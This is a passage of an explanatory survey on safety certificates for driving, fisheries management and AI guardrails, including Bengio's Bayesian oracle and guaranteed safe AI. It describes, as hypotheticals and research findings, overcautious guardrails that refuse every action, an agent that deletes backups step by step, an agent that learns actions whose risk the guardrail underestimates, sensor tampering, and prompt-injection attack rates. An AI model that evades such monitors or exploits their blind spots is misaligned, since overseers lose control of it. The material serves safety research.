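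Checking this growth for every disturbance would be as cautious as a worst-case analysis, so the computer checks a random sample of disturbances, each at every state. It can do this because the formula is known. The result is the strict kind of guarantee, in which the growth fails with a probability of at most p from every state. The number of samples needed depends on p, the confidence level and the number of coefficients in h. With p = 0.03, 99.9% confidence and a fourth-degree polynomial in two variables, about 1,500 samples are enough.

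One of their examples has a worst case that one can calculate by hand. A point must stay within a distance of 1 from the centre of a disc, and its distance r follows

r⁺ = r·|0.5 + (0.4 + r²)·d|, with d between −1 and 1

The worst disturbance, d = 1, multiplies r by 0.9 + r². This is at most 1 if r² ≤ 0.1, so the largest robust invariant set covers 10% of the disc. Farther out, disturbances rarely push the point outward. Even at the edge, d must exceed 0.36 to do so, and its standard deviation in the simulation is only 0.07.

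The sampled method certifies 86.9% of the disc in this example, against 10% for the worst-case method. The guaranteed probability of staying safe is 97% from starting points that can reach the inner set in one step, 86% from those that need five steps and 63% from those that need fifteen. A point starting at a distance of 0.45 stays safe forever with a probability of at least 94%, while an earlier method that allows a 3% chance of failure at each step guarantees less than 5% after 100 steps.

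Wu and colleagues tested nine systems, with three random samples each. Four of them show the range of results, as shares of the permitted region:

| System | Worst-case method | Safe forever with at least 80% probability | With at least 50% probability | Largest certified region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | 10% | 43% | 74% | 86% |
| Two competing species | 79% | 89% | 92% | 92% |
| Example 4 | 30% | 57% | 64% | 64% |
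| Six-variable system | 7% | 19% | 73% | 100% |

Unlike the worst-case regions, the larger ones are not certain to be safe. For the six-variable system, the method certifies the whole permitted region, but the guaranteed probability of safety is below 50% in more than a quarter of it.

The inner set doesn't have to be the largest possible. In a single run for the two species, using an inner set that covered 12% of the region instead of about 66% reduced the largest certified region only from 94% to 89%.

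But Wu and colleagues prove that if no inner set exists, the probability of staying safe forever is zero from every starting state, provided the disturbances are independent and can come arbitrarily close to any permitted value. The system x⁺ = 0.5x + d with |d| ≤ 1.01 and a limit of 2 has no robust invariant set, so it will eventually leave its limits. This can take a very long time. If d is equally likely to take any permitted value and x starts at zero, the probability of leaving at each step is below one in 100 billion.

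The car between two others has the same problem if the car behind may accelerate. No inner set exists, so if the other two cars chose their accelerations independently at random, a collision would eventually happen. Real drivers try to avoid collisions, but a permanent certificate would have to rule out every combination of manoeuvres that traps the car. For a trip of limited length, it is enough to show that such combinations are rare.

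### Certificates for a limited number of steps

Over a limited number of steps, a certified probability can fall much faster than the true one. Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026), in *Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles*, use the same kind of barrier function as Cao and colleagues, but let it rise by b on average at each step. If it starts at a or less, the probability of becoming unsafe within H steps is at most a + b·H. Because a single function has to meet the same conditions however many steps remain, they also compute a separate function for each number of remaining steps, working backward from the last.

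Their comparison includes a system with two variables, both of which grow by 5% per step and receive random noise:

| Steps | Certified safety, one function | Certified safety, one function per step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 97% |
| 10 | 45% | 94% |
| 15 | 24% | 91% |
| 20 | 19% | 89% |

If the paper's noise figure of 0.01 is a standard deviation, this system almost certainly stays within its limits for 20 steps. The steep fall in the middle column then comes from the certificate, not the system. Over longer periods the system can leave its limits, because growth alone carries a variable from 0.05 past the limit of 0.5 in 48 steps.

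Moving obstacles make the difference larger. For an oscillator that must avoid one moving obstacle for 15 steps, the single function certifies 18% and the separate functions 79%. Each separate function can use the obstacle's position at its own step, so the calculation doesn't need extra variables for the obstacle. However, Mazouz and colleagues assume in these tests that the obstacle follows a known path, and other road users don't follow known paths.

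### When traffic differs from the sample

All sampled certificates assume that future traffic resembles the sample. The recorded-traffic results show how much this matters, because the everyday simulation and the emergency-braking tests use essentially the same two drivers. One keeps a minimum distance of 0.5 metres and brakes at up to 9 m/s², while the other keeps at least 4 metres but brakes at no more than 2 m/s². The weak-braking driver has the larger safe set in everyday traffic, but in the emergency tests its set is less than a third the size of the other's, because a long distance doesn't make up for weak braking when the car ahead stops hard. The bounds on p are also higher in the emergency tests, about tenfold for the weak-braking driver and seventeenfold for the other. Part of this increase reflects the smaller number of transitions, since there are only 48 emergency scenarios.

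A small change in driving conditions can raise p sharply. Suppose that a car with p = 0.001 moves to another city, where 1% of transitions involve situations that never occurred in the sample and the rest are as before. If the car leaves the set in all of the new situations, p rises to about 0.011, and the bound N·p reaches 100% after 91 steps instead of 1,000. Nobody can tell from the old data whether that 1% exists. Weng and colleagues warn that even their results for recorded traffic may not represent the drivers' actual safety, because they don't know how the publishers selected and processed the recordings.

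Sampling the worst manoeuvres protects against part of this problem. If the front car always brakes at 5 m/s² in the tests, it doesn't matter how often drivers brake hard in the new city. But the certificate doesn't cover a front car that brakes at 8 m/s² or a car that cuts in from the next lane.

An inner set offers similar protection, because while the car is inside it, the guarantee depends only on the limits of the manoeuvres and not on how often each one occurs. While the car is approaching the set, the guarantee still depends on the sampled frequencies. If p turns out to be 0.06 instead of 0.03, the guarantee for a five-step approach falls from 86% to 73%. The inner set also loses its guarantee if another driver exceeds the assumed limits.

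## Fishery management: safe sets for a poorly modelled ecosystem

Testers can restart a simulated car from the same situation thousands of times, but a fishery yields only one transition a year and can't be restarted. Its managers also have to estimate how many fish there are. Scientists have still calculated safe sets for fisheries using *viability theory*, the mathematics of keeping a controlled system within limits.

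The fish stock has to stay above a minimum so that it can replenish itself, and the yearly catch has to stay above a minimum so that people can make a living. The *viability kernel* is the set of states from which some sequence of catches keeps both above their minimums forever. The *robust* viability kernel contains only the states from which this works whatever errors occur within a stated bound. It is the largest robust invariant set that a controller can maintain.

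Suppose that a stock grows by 20% a year, up to a natural maximum of 120,000 tonnes. In thousands of tonnes,

next stock = 1.2 × stock − catch

Let the stock floor be 50 and the catch floor 15. A stock of 75 grows by exactly 15, so the kernel runs from 75 to 120. A stock of 70 is well above its floor but outside the kernel, because even if fishers take only the minimum, it shrinks to 69, then 67.8, and falls below 50 in the ninth year.

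If growth can fall short of the model by up to ε each year, the kernel begins at 75 + 5ε. For ε = 5 it runs from 100 to 120, for ε = 9 it contains only the maximum, 120, and for larger ε it is empty.

### The floors in European advice

The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) advises European governments on catches. *From model-based prescriptive advice to indicator-based interactive advice* (Trenkel, Rochet and Mesnil, 2007) describes how this advice traditionally relies on short-term projections, the spawning-stock biomass (the total weight of fish old enough to reproduce) and the rate at which fishing removes fish. If the spawning stock is above its floor, ICES recommends the highest fishing rate, up to a cap, that should keep it there next year, which is a plan with a one-step horizon and no terminal set.

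De Lara, Doyen and colleagues (2007), in *Is a management framework based on spawning-stock biomass indicators sustainable?*, tested whether the floor defines a set that managers can keep the stock in. For this, every stock above the floor must have a permitted fishing rate that leaves it above the floor a year later. Less fishing always leaves more fish in their model, so it is enough to check the case without any fishing. The difficulty is that stocks of the same weight can consist of very different ages. In the worst case, all the spawning fish belong to the oldest group. If recruitment (the number of young fish joining the stock) doesn't depend on the size of the stock, the condition becomes

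surviving share of the oldest group × floor + spawning weight of the recruits ≥ floor

Northern hake can never meet this condition, because its recruits are too young to spawn. Its floor is 100,000 tonnes, and about 18% of old hake die of natural causes each year. A spawning stock of 100,000 tonnes of the oldest fish therefore shrinks to 82,000 tonnes in a year, even without fishing. Raising the floor doesn't help, since 82% of any floor is less than the floor. ICES uses a precautionary level of 140,000 tonnes to allow for errors in the stock estimate. A stock of the oldest fish that started at that level would fall below 100,000 tonnes in the second year instead of the first.

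Anchovy in the Bay of Biscay can pass, because they spawn at the age of one. The model drops them after the age of three, so in the worst case next year's spawning stock consists only of recruits. The floor is 21,000 tonnes, or about 1.3 billion recruits at 16 grams each. The results depend on what one assumes about recruitment:

| Assumed recruitment | Recruits next year, worst case | Can managers keep the floor? |
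|---|---|---|
| Average of 1987–2004 | 224,000 tonnes | yes |
| Geometric mean of poor years | 114,000 tonnes | yes |
| As in 2002 | 63,000 tonnes | yes |
| As in 2004 | 11,000 tonnes | no |
| Proportional to the spawning stock | 84% of the spawning stock | no |
| Ricker formula (very large stocks have few young) | close to zero | no |

The 2002 value was the lowest on record at the time. An analyst who used it as the worst case would have found recruitment to be three times what the floor required. Two years later, recruitment was only about half the requirement.

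The last two failures are less informative about the anchovy. De Lara and colleagues attribute the failure under proportional recruitment to a population that shrinks over time. But with their figures, an unfished population would eventually grow by about 29% a year, because anchovy spawn at ages one, two and three. The test fails because it also covers stocks consisting entirely of three-year-olds. Under the Ricker formula, it fails only for stocks with more than about 286,000 tonnes of three-year-olds and no younger fish. De Lara and colleagues themselves call this case unrealistic, and recruitment in the model could never produce more than about 53,000 tonnes of three-year-olds. The floor would pass if the test excluded such impossible stocks.

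So a failed test doesn't mean that the viability kernel is empty. It may still be possible to fish hake sustainably, but managers need to know more than the weight of the spawning stock. That weight doesn't show the ages of the fish, much as the codes of some latent models don't record the position of a cart.

### Hake and anchovy off Peru

A stock also depends on the other species around it. De Lara, Ocaña and colleagues (2011), in *Ecosystem Viable Yields*, calculated a viability kernel for Peruvian anchovy and the hake that eat them. They fitted five coefficients to yearly data from 1971 to 1981. With A and H as the anchovy and hake stocks in millions of tonnes, the model without fishing is approximately

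next A = A × (2.25 − 0.034·A − 1.22·H)

next H = H × (0.945 + 0.048·A)

The stock floors are 7 million tonnes of anchovy and 200,000 tonnes of hake. According to the model, the fishery could have guaranteed yearly catches of 5,399,000 tonnes of anchovy and 56,800 tonnes of hake from 1971 onward. The proof relies on fishing both stocks down to exactly their floors within a year, then catching each year's growth. This works if the model is exact, but once the stocks are at their floors, any shortfall in growth pushes a stock below its floor or the catch below its guarantee.

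The floors also affect each other. Raising the hake floor by 100,000 tonnes would lower the guaranteed anchovy catch by about 854,000 tonnes a year, because the additional hake would eat that much when the anchovy are at their floor. De Lara and colleagues therefore want authorities to set floors for the whole ecosystem rather than for each species. They regard the guaranteed catches as crisis limits, not targets. Peru's quotas for 2006, 4,250,000 tonnes of anchovy and 55,000 of hake, were close to these limits. The researchers take this as a sign that their figures are reasonable, though they warn that the model describes the ecosystem of thirty years earlier.

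Regnier and De Lara (2014), in *Robust Viable Analysis of an Ecosystem Model*, add model error to the same equations and require much smaller catches of 2 million tonnes of anchovy and 5,000 tonnes of hake. They compare the model's growth factors with those implied by each year's data. The errors ranged from −0.25 to +1.54 for anchovy and from −0.38 to +0.088 for hake. An error of +1.54 means that the anchovy stock before fishing exceeded the prediction by about one and a half times its initial size.

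They then compute the states from which some fishing strategy keeps all four floors for a given number of years, whatever sequence of errors occurs:

| Errors that can occur each year | Robust viability kernel |
|---|---|
| None | largest |
| The ten observed pairs of errors, or none | smaller |
| 900 pairs covering the whole observed range | smaller still |
| Two pairs: lowest anchovy growth with lowest or highest hake growth | same as with 900 pairs |
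| The same two pairs, more than 20% larger | empty |

Much of the shrinkage comes from the hake. If both stocks are at their floors, the model predicts that the hake will grow from 200,000 to 257,000 tonnes. With the worst observed error, the hake stock falls to 181,000 tonnes even without fishing. Keeping it at 200,000 tonnes while still catching 5,000 tonnes requires at least 9.5 million tonnes of anchovy for the hake to eat, far more than the anchovy floor.

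In the terms used for linear systems, the critical disturbance factor of this fishery is about 1.2. The true factor may be a little higher, because the calculation is somewhat cautious. It discards a state on its grid unless all neighbouring grid points around the possible next states are safe. When Regnier and De Lara raised the highest hake error alone, the kernel grew. This was possible because they replaced one of the two error pairs instead of adding a new one, and only adding possible errors is guaranteed not to enlarge a robust kernel.

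A reserve of 20% is small for an error range taken from ten yearly transitions. If yearly errors were independent and followed the same distribution, the next year would have a 1 in 11 chance of setting a new low for anchovy growth. The two papers also chose a period with no strong El Niño in its middle, although El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, strongly affects the anchovy.

Only the first of the pairs of stocks observed from 1971 to 1981 lies in the robust kernel. Catches in 1971 were very high, and the stocks then remained far below their floors for 14 years.

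### The yearly cycle as repeated certification

Each year, scientists survey the stock, refit their model and recommend a new quota. The survey replaces last year's prediction with a new estimate, so prediction errors don't accumulate from quota to quota. If recruitment was poor last year, the next survey should find fewer fish, and managers can reduce the catch. But the robust kernel for Peru assumes that managers know both stocks exactly. *Viability Analysis of Management Frameworks for Fisheries* warns that stock estimates, which commonly rely on catches, are often less reliable than managers need. If boats get better at finding the remaining fish, catches can stay high while the stock declines.

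Suppose surveys of the simple stock are always 10 too high. A stock of 70 then appears to be 80, which is inside the kernel that starts at 75. With the minimum catch, the yearly readings fall to 79, 77.8, 76.4 and 74.6, so managers need four years to notice that the stock is outside the kernel, and by then it is really 64.6. Closing the fishery for a year would raise it to about 77.6, but would break the catch floor. The first new reading contains a clue, since the model predicts 81 and the survey finds 79, but a difference of 2 is easy to mistake for ordinary survey noise.

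Even a perfect survey doesn't reveal at once that the stock has begun to grow more slowly. Suppose that growth drops from 20% to 10% a year when the stock is at 100. The largest possible stock now grows by only 12, less than the catch floor of 15, so the kernel is empty. If the refitted model uses the average growth of the past ten years, it adapts slowly:

| Years since the change | Actual stock | Estimated growth | Apparent start of the kernel | Verdict |
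|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 19% | 78.9 | safe |
| 2 | 89.5 | 18% | 83.3 | safe |
| 3 | 83.5 | 17% | 88.2 | unsafe |

The first two verdicts are false. Even in the third year, the model implies that the stock would be safe again if it recovered to 88.2, but no stock size can sustain the required catch. A shorter averaging period would detect the change sooner but would also react more to random good and bad years.

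Changes of this kind occur in Peru, where periods dominated by anchovy alternate with periods dominated by sardines. According to *Ecosystem Viable Yields*, the rate at which hake preyed on anchovy rose about fivefold on average during the 1970s. The model uses a fixed coefficient for this rate, and if it rose fivefold, anchovy at the floor would shrink by about 20% a year even without fishing. This would be an error of almost −1 in the anchovy growth factor, four times the worst value in the robust analysis.

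Some newer work adjusts the rules themselves. *Dynamic harvest control rules for fish stocks with time-varying productivity* reports growing evidence that the mortality of young fish changes over time, which would mean the reference points should change too. It finds that adaptive rules preserve more of the stock in unproductive periods and allow larger catches when productivity recovers. *Robust management procedures and advice for data limited stocks* (2024) describes rules that set the quota according to how uncertain the estimates are. Both approaches require data that show the change or the uncertainty.

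### States that are safe without management

Calling every state in a viability kernel safe assumes that managers will take the right action every year forever. *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states* (Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes safety that depends on management from safety that needs none. It studies simple models of the climate, ecosystems and economies. A *shelter* is a region where the system stays within its limits by itself. It lies inside the larger *manageable region*, which corresponds to the viability kernel and where suitable management can keep the system within those limits.

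One example is a field where two types of plant compete, each changing the soil to its own advantage. Plants must cover at least 65% of the field. At the usual harvest rate, the more productive type settles at 79% cover if it dominates, so the states around this point form a shelter. The less productive type settles at only 52%. Halving the harvest rate raises its cover to 79%, but only while the restriction lasts.

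Managers can also protect the productive type until it takes over. During the takeover, cover temporarily falls below the 65% limit because both types grow poorly in mixed soil. Managers must therefore choose between restricting the harvest forever and violating the limit once to reach a state that is safe without management. A certificate that forbids any violation would rule out the second option.

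If the required cover is 45% instead of 65%, the less productive type meets it without any restriction, and its surroundings become a second shelter, although the plants behave as before.

Heitzig and colleagues require a system to withstand very small disturbances. This is weaker than robustness to an error of a stated size, so their regions contain no margin for a poor model. Their examples have only two or three variables, and finding the regions' boundaries in larger models takes special algorithms. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) uses such algorithms to classify the regions automatically.

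### Who sets the floors, and what happens when they fall

People must choose the floors, because the calculation doesn't determine them. Biologists usually propose the stock floors through ICES or national bodies, while Regnier and De Lara leave the catch floors to policymakers. People must also choose what to measure, and the same problem arises with AI systems acting in society. In the plant example, the limit on cover is meant to ensure a minimum harvest. But when the less productive plant dominates, halving the harvest rate raises the cover and reduces the steady harvest from about 0.105 to 0.079 in the model's units. Managers who want a large harvest would therefore choose the unrestricted state, which the cover limit forbids.

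Lowering a floor may restore an empty kernel, but only if it is the right floor. In the simple fishery, the kernel is empty when growth can fall short by 10 each year. Lowering the stock floor from 50 to 30 doesn't change this. With the worst errors, even a stock that starts at 120 falls below 50 in year 15 and below 30 in year 17, so the lower floor delays the breach by only two years. Lowering the catch floor from 15 to 13 creates a kernel from 115 to 120. As in the unstable linear example, whether a kernel exists depends on the balance of growth, correction and error, not on the width of the permitted range. In the Peruvian model, a smaller anchovy catch would help both species, because it leaves the hake more to eat.

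*Viable harvest of monotone bioeconomic models* (2009) derives upper bounds on the catch that any fishery of a certain type can sustain. The bounds depend only on the model's coefficients, so managers can test a required minimum catch against them without knowing the current stock. If the minimum exceeds the bound, no yearly adjustments can make the plan sustainable. Landings of Chilean sea bass exceeded their bound, while those of alfonsino stayed below theirs from 1998 to 2005.

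Managers could also lower the stock floor each year to just below what the survey finds. Every yearly check would pass while the stock declined toward zero. Here the error accumulates in the floor itself, and a more accurate survey wouldn't stop it. A floor protects the stock only if managers never treat an approaching breach as a reason to lower it.

Managers can also keep the floors and accept some risk of violating them. Regnier and De Lara point out that eliminating all risk is costly and hard to justify when no catastrophic or irreversible event is likely. *Stochastic viability* therefore ranks strategies by their probability of meeting all the floors over a given period. *Risk and Sustainability* (2012) applies this to a Chilean fishery exposed to El Niño and calculates which combinations of floors are achievable at each level of risk. Policymakers can then see how much catch they must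 give up for a higher stock floor or a lower risk. *A stochastic viability approach to ecosystem-based fisheries management* looks for strategies that satisfy both conservation and economic goals in a fishery with several species and fleets.

As with the driving certificates, these probabilities fall as the period gets longer, and they hold only while bad years are as frequent as in the model. If El Niño becomes more frequent, a strategy can fall in the ranking even if the stock, the fleet and the floors stay the same.

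## The Bayesian guardrail: a harm limit checked before every action

The fishery studies start from one model and allow for a range of errors around it. An AI agent that operates software or advises people may face a harder problem, because very different theories of the world can fit everything it has observed. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that keeps many theories and weights them by the evidence. Before every action, the guardrail cautiously estimates the chance of harm and blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a limit. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio presents this as an addition to tests for dangerous behaviour, which he considers useful but insufficient.

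The weights follow Bayes' rule. After each observation, the guardrail multiplies a theory's weight by the probability that the theory gave to that observation, then rescales all weights so that they add up to 1. Suppose three theories are left, and the agent proposes an action:

| Theory | Weight | Chance of harm | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 1% | 0.007 |
| B | 0.2 | 10% | 0.02 |
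| C | 0.1 | 50% | 0.05 |

The weighted average is 7.7%, so a guardrail that compares the average with a limit of 10% permits the action, which is a bad mistake if C is the true theory. Using the highest estimate of any theory would be safe as long as the true theory is on the list, but for almost any action, some far-fetched theory will predict harm. The guardrail therefore needs a rule for dropping implausible theories that is unlikely to drop the true one.

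### Two bounds and what they assume

If the observations are independent and all come from the same distribution, the guardrail can pick the theory with the largest product of weight and chance of harm, and use that theory's chance of harm as its estimate. In the example, the theory is C and the estimate is 50%. Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough observations, this estimate is never below the true chance of harm. The true theory's weight approaches 1, so it eventually exceeds every other theory's. From then on, the selected theory's weight is no larger than the true theory's, but its product is at least as large, so its chance of harm must be at least as high.

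The proof doesn't give the number of observations needed, and with fewer the estimate can be far too low. If the true theory predicts that harm is certain but has a weight of only 0.001, and a rival with the remaining weight predicts a 1% chance of harm, the rule selects the rival.

An agent's observations are not independent, because its actions influence what it sees. The true theory's weight may then never approach 1, but with probability at least 1 − δ, it never falls below δ times its starting value. The reciprocal of that weight doesn't grow on average, so the gambler's argument from the robot filters proves the bound.

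For this case, the guardrail sorts the theories by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all heavier ones. Its estimate is the highest chance of harm under any theory it keeps. In the example, α = 0.15 keeps A and B and gives an estimate of 10%, while α = 0.05 also keeps C and gives 50%. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's starting weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is at least the true chance of harm for every action at every step.

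This guarantee is weaker because it can fail with probability δ and the list of plausible theories may never shrink to the true one, but it applies from the first step. It requires a very small α. With 1,000 equally weighted theories and δ = 5%, α must be below 0.00005, so theories with hardly any support can still block an action.

Both bounds require the true theory to be on the list with a starting weight above zero. Bengio and colleagues show what can happen otherwise with a fair coin and two theories that are wrong in opposite directions. Suppose one theory gives heads a 70% chance and the other gives it 30%. A fair coin could easily land heads 55 times in 100 tosses, but that result favours the 70% theory by about 4,800 to 1. A later surplus of tails reverses the odds, and the weights never settle. If tails means harm, a guardrail with α = 0.01 would estimate the risk at 30% after those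 100 tosses, although the true risk is 50%. Leaving out the true theory is like setting the disturbance bound of a robust invariant set too low.

The data may also fail to distinguish two theories that matter for safety. For example, one theory may predict when harm occurs and another when a sensor records it. Their predictions agree as long as the sensor works. With a small enough α, the guardrail very probably keeps both theories, so it can block a first attempt to disable the sensor if tampering counts as harm under the first theory. Once the sensor has failed, its readings favour the wrong theory.

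### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated *bandit*, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown average rewards. Each of the ten actions has a random selection of ten possible features. An action's mean reward is the number of its features that appear on a hidden list, and each reward varies around that mean with random noise that has a standard deviation of 1. Each feature is either on the list or not, so there are 1,024 possible lists. These are the theories, and they all start with the same weight.

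If a single reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. Otherwise the episode ends after 25 actions, or earlier if the guardrail rejects all ten arms. The agent prefers actions with high expected rewards, which are also the dangerous ones. Bengio and colleagues intend this as a model of situations in which profit conflicts with safety.

The threshold is the average, over episodes, of the best action's mean reward, which works out at about 4.12. For an agent that always repeats actions with the same mean reward, the set-up implies:

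| Mean reward | Chance of explosion per action | Chance within 25 actions | Average total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002% | 0.05% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.09% | 2% | 25 |
| 2 | 1.7% | 35% | 41 |
| 3 | 13% | 97% | 22 |
| 4 | 45% | nearly 100% | 9 |

The experiment compared four kinds of guardrail over 10,000 episodes, with different limits on the estimated chance of explosion:

| Guardrail | Explosions and reward |
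|---|---|
| "Cheating": knows the true theory | almost no explosions at low limits, many at a limit of 10% |
| Weighted average of all theories | no explosions at low limits; frequent ones at higher limits, generally with less reward than the cheating guardrail |
| Bound for dependent data, α near 1 | rarely rejects an action; frequent explosions and more reward, until early explosions begin to reduce the reward at a limit of 10% |
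| Bound for dependent data, middling α | similar to the weighted average, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
| Bound for dependent data, α near 0 | rejects almost everything, even at higher limits; few explosions and little reward |
| Bound for independent data | about as conservative as the previous one |

The last guardrail has no guarantee here because the agent's choices depend on earlier rewards. The intermediate values of α have no guarantee either. Each theory starts with a weight of 1/1,024, so the theorem's guarantee is lost once α exceeds about 0.001.

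Bengio and colleagues also measured how often the estimate was high enough when an agent acted at random without a guardrail. For larger α, it was high enough much more often than the theorem requires, but mostly for fairly harmless actions. When an action had a true 50% chance of causing an explosion, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated that chance.

### When the guardrail refuses everything

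When α is small, the guardrail refuses almost every action because of the theories it keeps at the first step of an episode. If α is small enough for the guarantee to hold, it keeps all 1,024 theories at that step, including the one in which every feature adds to the reward. Under that theory, a typical action with five features has a mean reward of 5 and an 81% chance of causing an explosion, whereas the average chance over all theories is about 14%.

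With a limit of 10%, the guardrail can therefore permit only actions with at most two features. About 57% of episodes contain no such action, so they end before the agent acts. With a limit of 1%, about 90% of episodes end this way. Yet at the 10% limit, the cheating guardrail would permit at least one action in about 97% of episodes.

The difference between the cautious estimate and the true chance of harm acts as a margin. When it is too large, the guardrail rejects every action, even if several are safe enough. This corresponds to a tightened set being empty. More data would reduce the margin, but the agent can't collect any if it isn't allowed to act. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems and suggest that the agent could learn from a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour.

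In the bandit, the guardrail can end the episode safely by refusing every action. It can't make a fast-moving car safe that way, so a guardrail for a car would need a certified backup action, as the predictive controllers do.

### Dividing a total risk over many actions

A small risk per action builds up over a run, as the exit probabilities do in the driving certificates. With a limit of 1% per action, the probability of harm over 100 independent actions can reach about 63%. Bengio and colleagues note that 25 actions, each with a 10% chance of harm, would have about a 93% chance of causing harm.

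The simplest way to keep the total probability of harm within 1% over 100 actions is to limit each action to 0.01%. This works even if the harms are not independent, because the probability that at least one action causes harm is never more than the sum of the individual probabilities. Assuming independence would raise the limit per action only to 0.01005%.

Such a limit can exclude nearly every useful action. In the bandit, a total limit of 1% over 25 actions allows 0.04% for each, which rules out every action with a mean reward of 1 or more, so the agent could earn nothing on average. In about two thirds of episodes, all ten actions have a mean reward of at least 1, so even the cheating guardrail would reject them all at the start.

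The probability δ that the cautious estimate fails counts only once toward the total, because the bound for dependent data covers all steps at once. If the total is 1% and δ is 0.5%, the remaining 0.5% can be split among 100 actions, at 0.005% each.

A guardrail can also divide the allowed risk unevenly among actions, by starting with a budget of 1% and subtracting the estimated risk of each action it permits. If 99 routine actions have an estimated risk of 0.001% each, they use up about 0.1%, which leaves room for one important action with a risk of 0.9%. A fixed limit of 0.01% per action would block that action. But if the agent uses up its budget early, the guardrail will block every risky action after that, however useful it is.

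Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, apply a shared budget to language-model agents that use tools. Before each step, their method samples several possible outcomes and computes a risk score that gives the worst ones the most weight. This score must fit within the remaining budget. They tested the method against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in the agent's input or in material that the agent reads. With the language model Llama3-70B, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 88% to 44%, and that of indirect attacks from 46% to 14%. The best of the other defences tested left these rates at 71% and 35%. The other defences mostly change the wording or layout of the prompt, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from sharing the budget. The risk scores come from rules and a language model and are not probabilities,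 so staying within the budget doesn't bound the chance of harm.

### Harm from actions that are each harmless

Even a well-divided budget doesn't account for harm that no single action causes. Suppose an agent tidies up a server and deletes the ten backup copies of a database one after another. The first nine deletions lose no data, so their estimated harm is zero and they use none of the budget. A guardrail that takes the earlier deletions into account will block the tenth, but by then one disk failure is enough to destroy the last copy.

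The guardrail of Bengio and colleagues may use the whole history, so it can detect that the tenth deletion is dangerous. But if "harm" means harm in the next state, the estimate leaves out the loss of later options, much like a predictive controller without a terminal set. The definition of harm could also include entering a state from which the agent can no longer reliably avoid harm. The guardrail would then need something like the viability kernel of a fishery, calculated under every plausible theory.

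In a driving task in *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025), the agent failed in 55.6% of cases with a guardrail trained on immediate consequences and in 18.8% with one trained on long-term consequences. The gap was much smaller between two versions with privileged information (16.2% against 13.2%). So training on long-term consequences helps most when the guardrail has limited information.

Two papers address the same problem for language-model agents. *PASTABench* (2026) criticises checks that treat each action in isolation. It provides simulated action sequences labelled with the first sign of risk and the point after which continuing would cause irreversible harm, so researchers can test whether a guardrail intervenes between the two. *DreamGuard* (2026) gives each proposed action one score for immediate danger and another for the risk accumulated so far, and can pause the agent based on the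 second score alone.

### LawZero's version

Bengio's nonprofit LawZero is developing a related guardrail as part of a system called Scientist AI. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) replace the explicit list of theories with a trained predictor, which estimates how likely a statement is given the data. The guardrail uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if the system releases an answer and if it withholds the answer. It blocks the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, log(p/(1 − p)), by at least a set threshold.

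The predictor approximates the weighted average of all theories, and the threshold is supposed to be low enough to allow for its errors. In the example with theories A, B and C, this guardrail would use 7.7% instead of 50%, so it is closer to the average guardrail in the bandit than to either of the cautious ones. The design also depends on the assumption that withholding an answer is the safe choice. Other situations need a separate analysis, according to the paper.

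With a threshold of 0.1, each answer may raise the odds of harm by up to about 10%. If 100 answers did so and the increases compounded, the odds would grow about 22,000-fold, and a one-in-a-million risk would become about 2%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit for the whole deployment, and acknowledge that checking each answer doesn't guarantee that this limit is met. Dividing the total among the answers would require proving how the individual increases relate to the total, and they leave that proof to the designers of a concrete system.

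Their main theorem addresses a different danger, that training might produce a predictor that hides harm. They give the example of a mental-health chatbot that could seriously harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly accepted 100 critical replies to each of them. If 1% of possible predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this number is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. If a common cause made the same 1% of predictors misjudge an entire type of conversation, the share would still be 1%. The actual bound is the product of two quantities that nobody can compute directly in practice, and it doesn't show whether the training data contain enough information to recognise the harm.

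The 2026 paper contains no experiment. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes monitoring other AI systems and blocking their harmful actions as an intended use, and says the paper proposes experiments to test its assumptions. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, the immediate goal is a guardrail that can be attached to existing models. In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chip maker NVIDIA for training and evaluating the main components at scale.

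The bandit simulation is therefore the only experiment in the two guardrail papers by Bengio and his co-authors. In it, a computer can update the weights of all 1,024 theories exactly, and the true theory is always among them. For a general AI system, a complete theory of the world would be too large to write down, and a neural network would have to approximate the theories' weights. The 2024 paper also warns that the agent proposing the actions might learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates.

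## Guaranteed safe AI: verifying plans against a model of the world

The Bayesian guardrail estimates the chance of harm before each action. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stricter rule, under which an AI system's output takes effect only with a checked guarantee that it is safe. Its 17 authors, who include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the physicist Max Tegmark and Bengio, argue that testing alone can't justify enough confidence in powerful AI, because testers may miss serious failures. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, for example, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

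The proposal has three components:

- The *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
- The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* checks whether an output meets the specification in the world model and, if so, issues a certificate that others can audit.

Suppose an AI system plans deliveries of a medicine to a region's hospitals. The world model covers stocks, deliveries and demand, and the specification is that the hospitals never run out. The planner can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the verifier examines only the plan. Finding a proof may take enormous effort, but a few hundred lines of human-written code can check it. When a full proof is out of reach, Dalrymple and colleagues also accept a proven upper limit on the probability of harm or, failing that, an estimate that converges to such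 a limit with more computation. Their position paper has no experiments and only briefly sketches applications.

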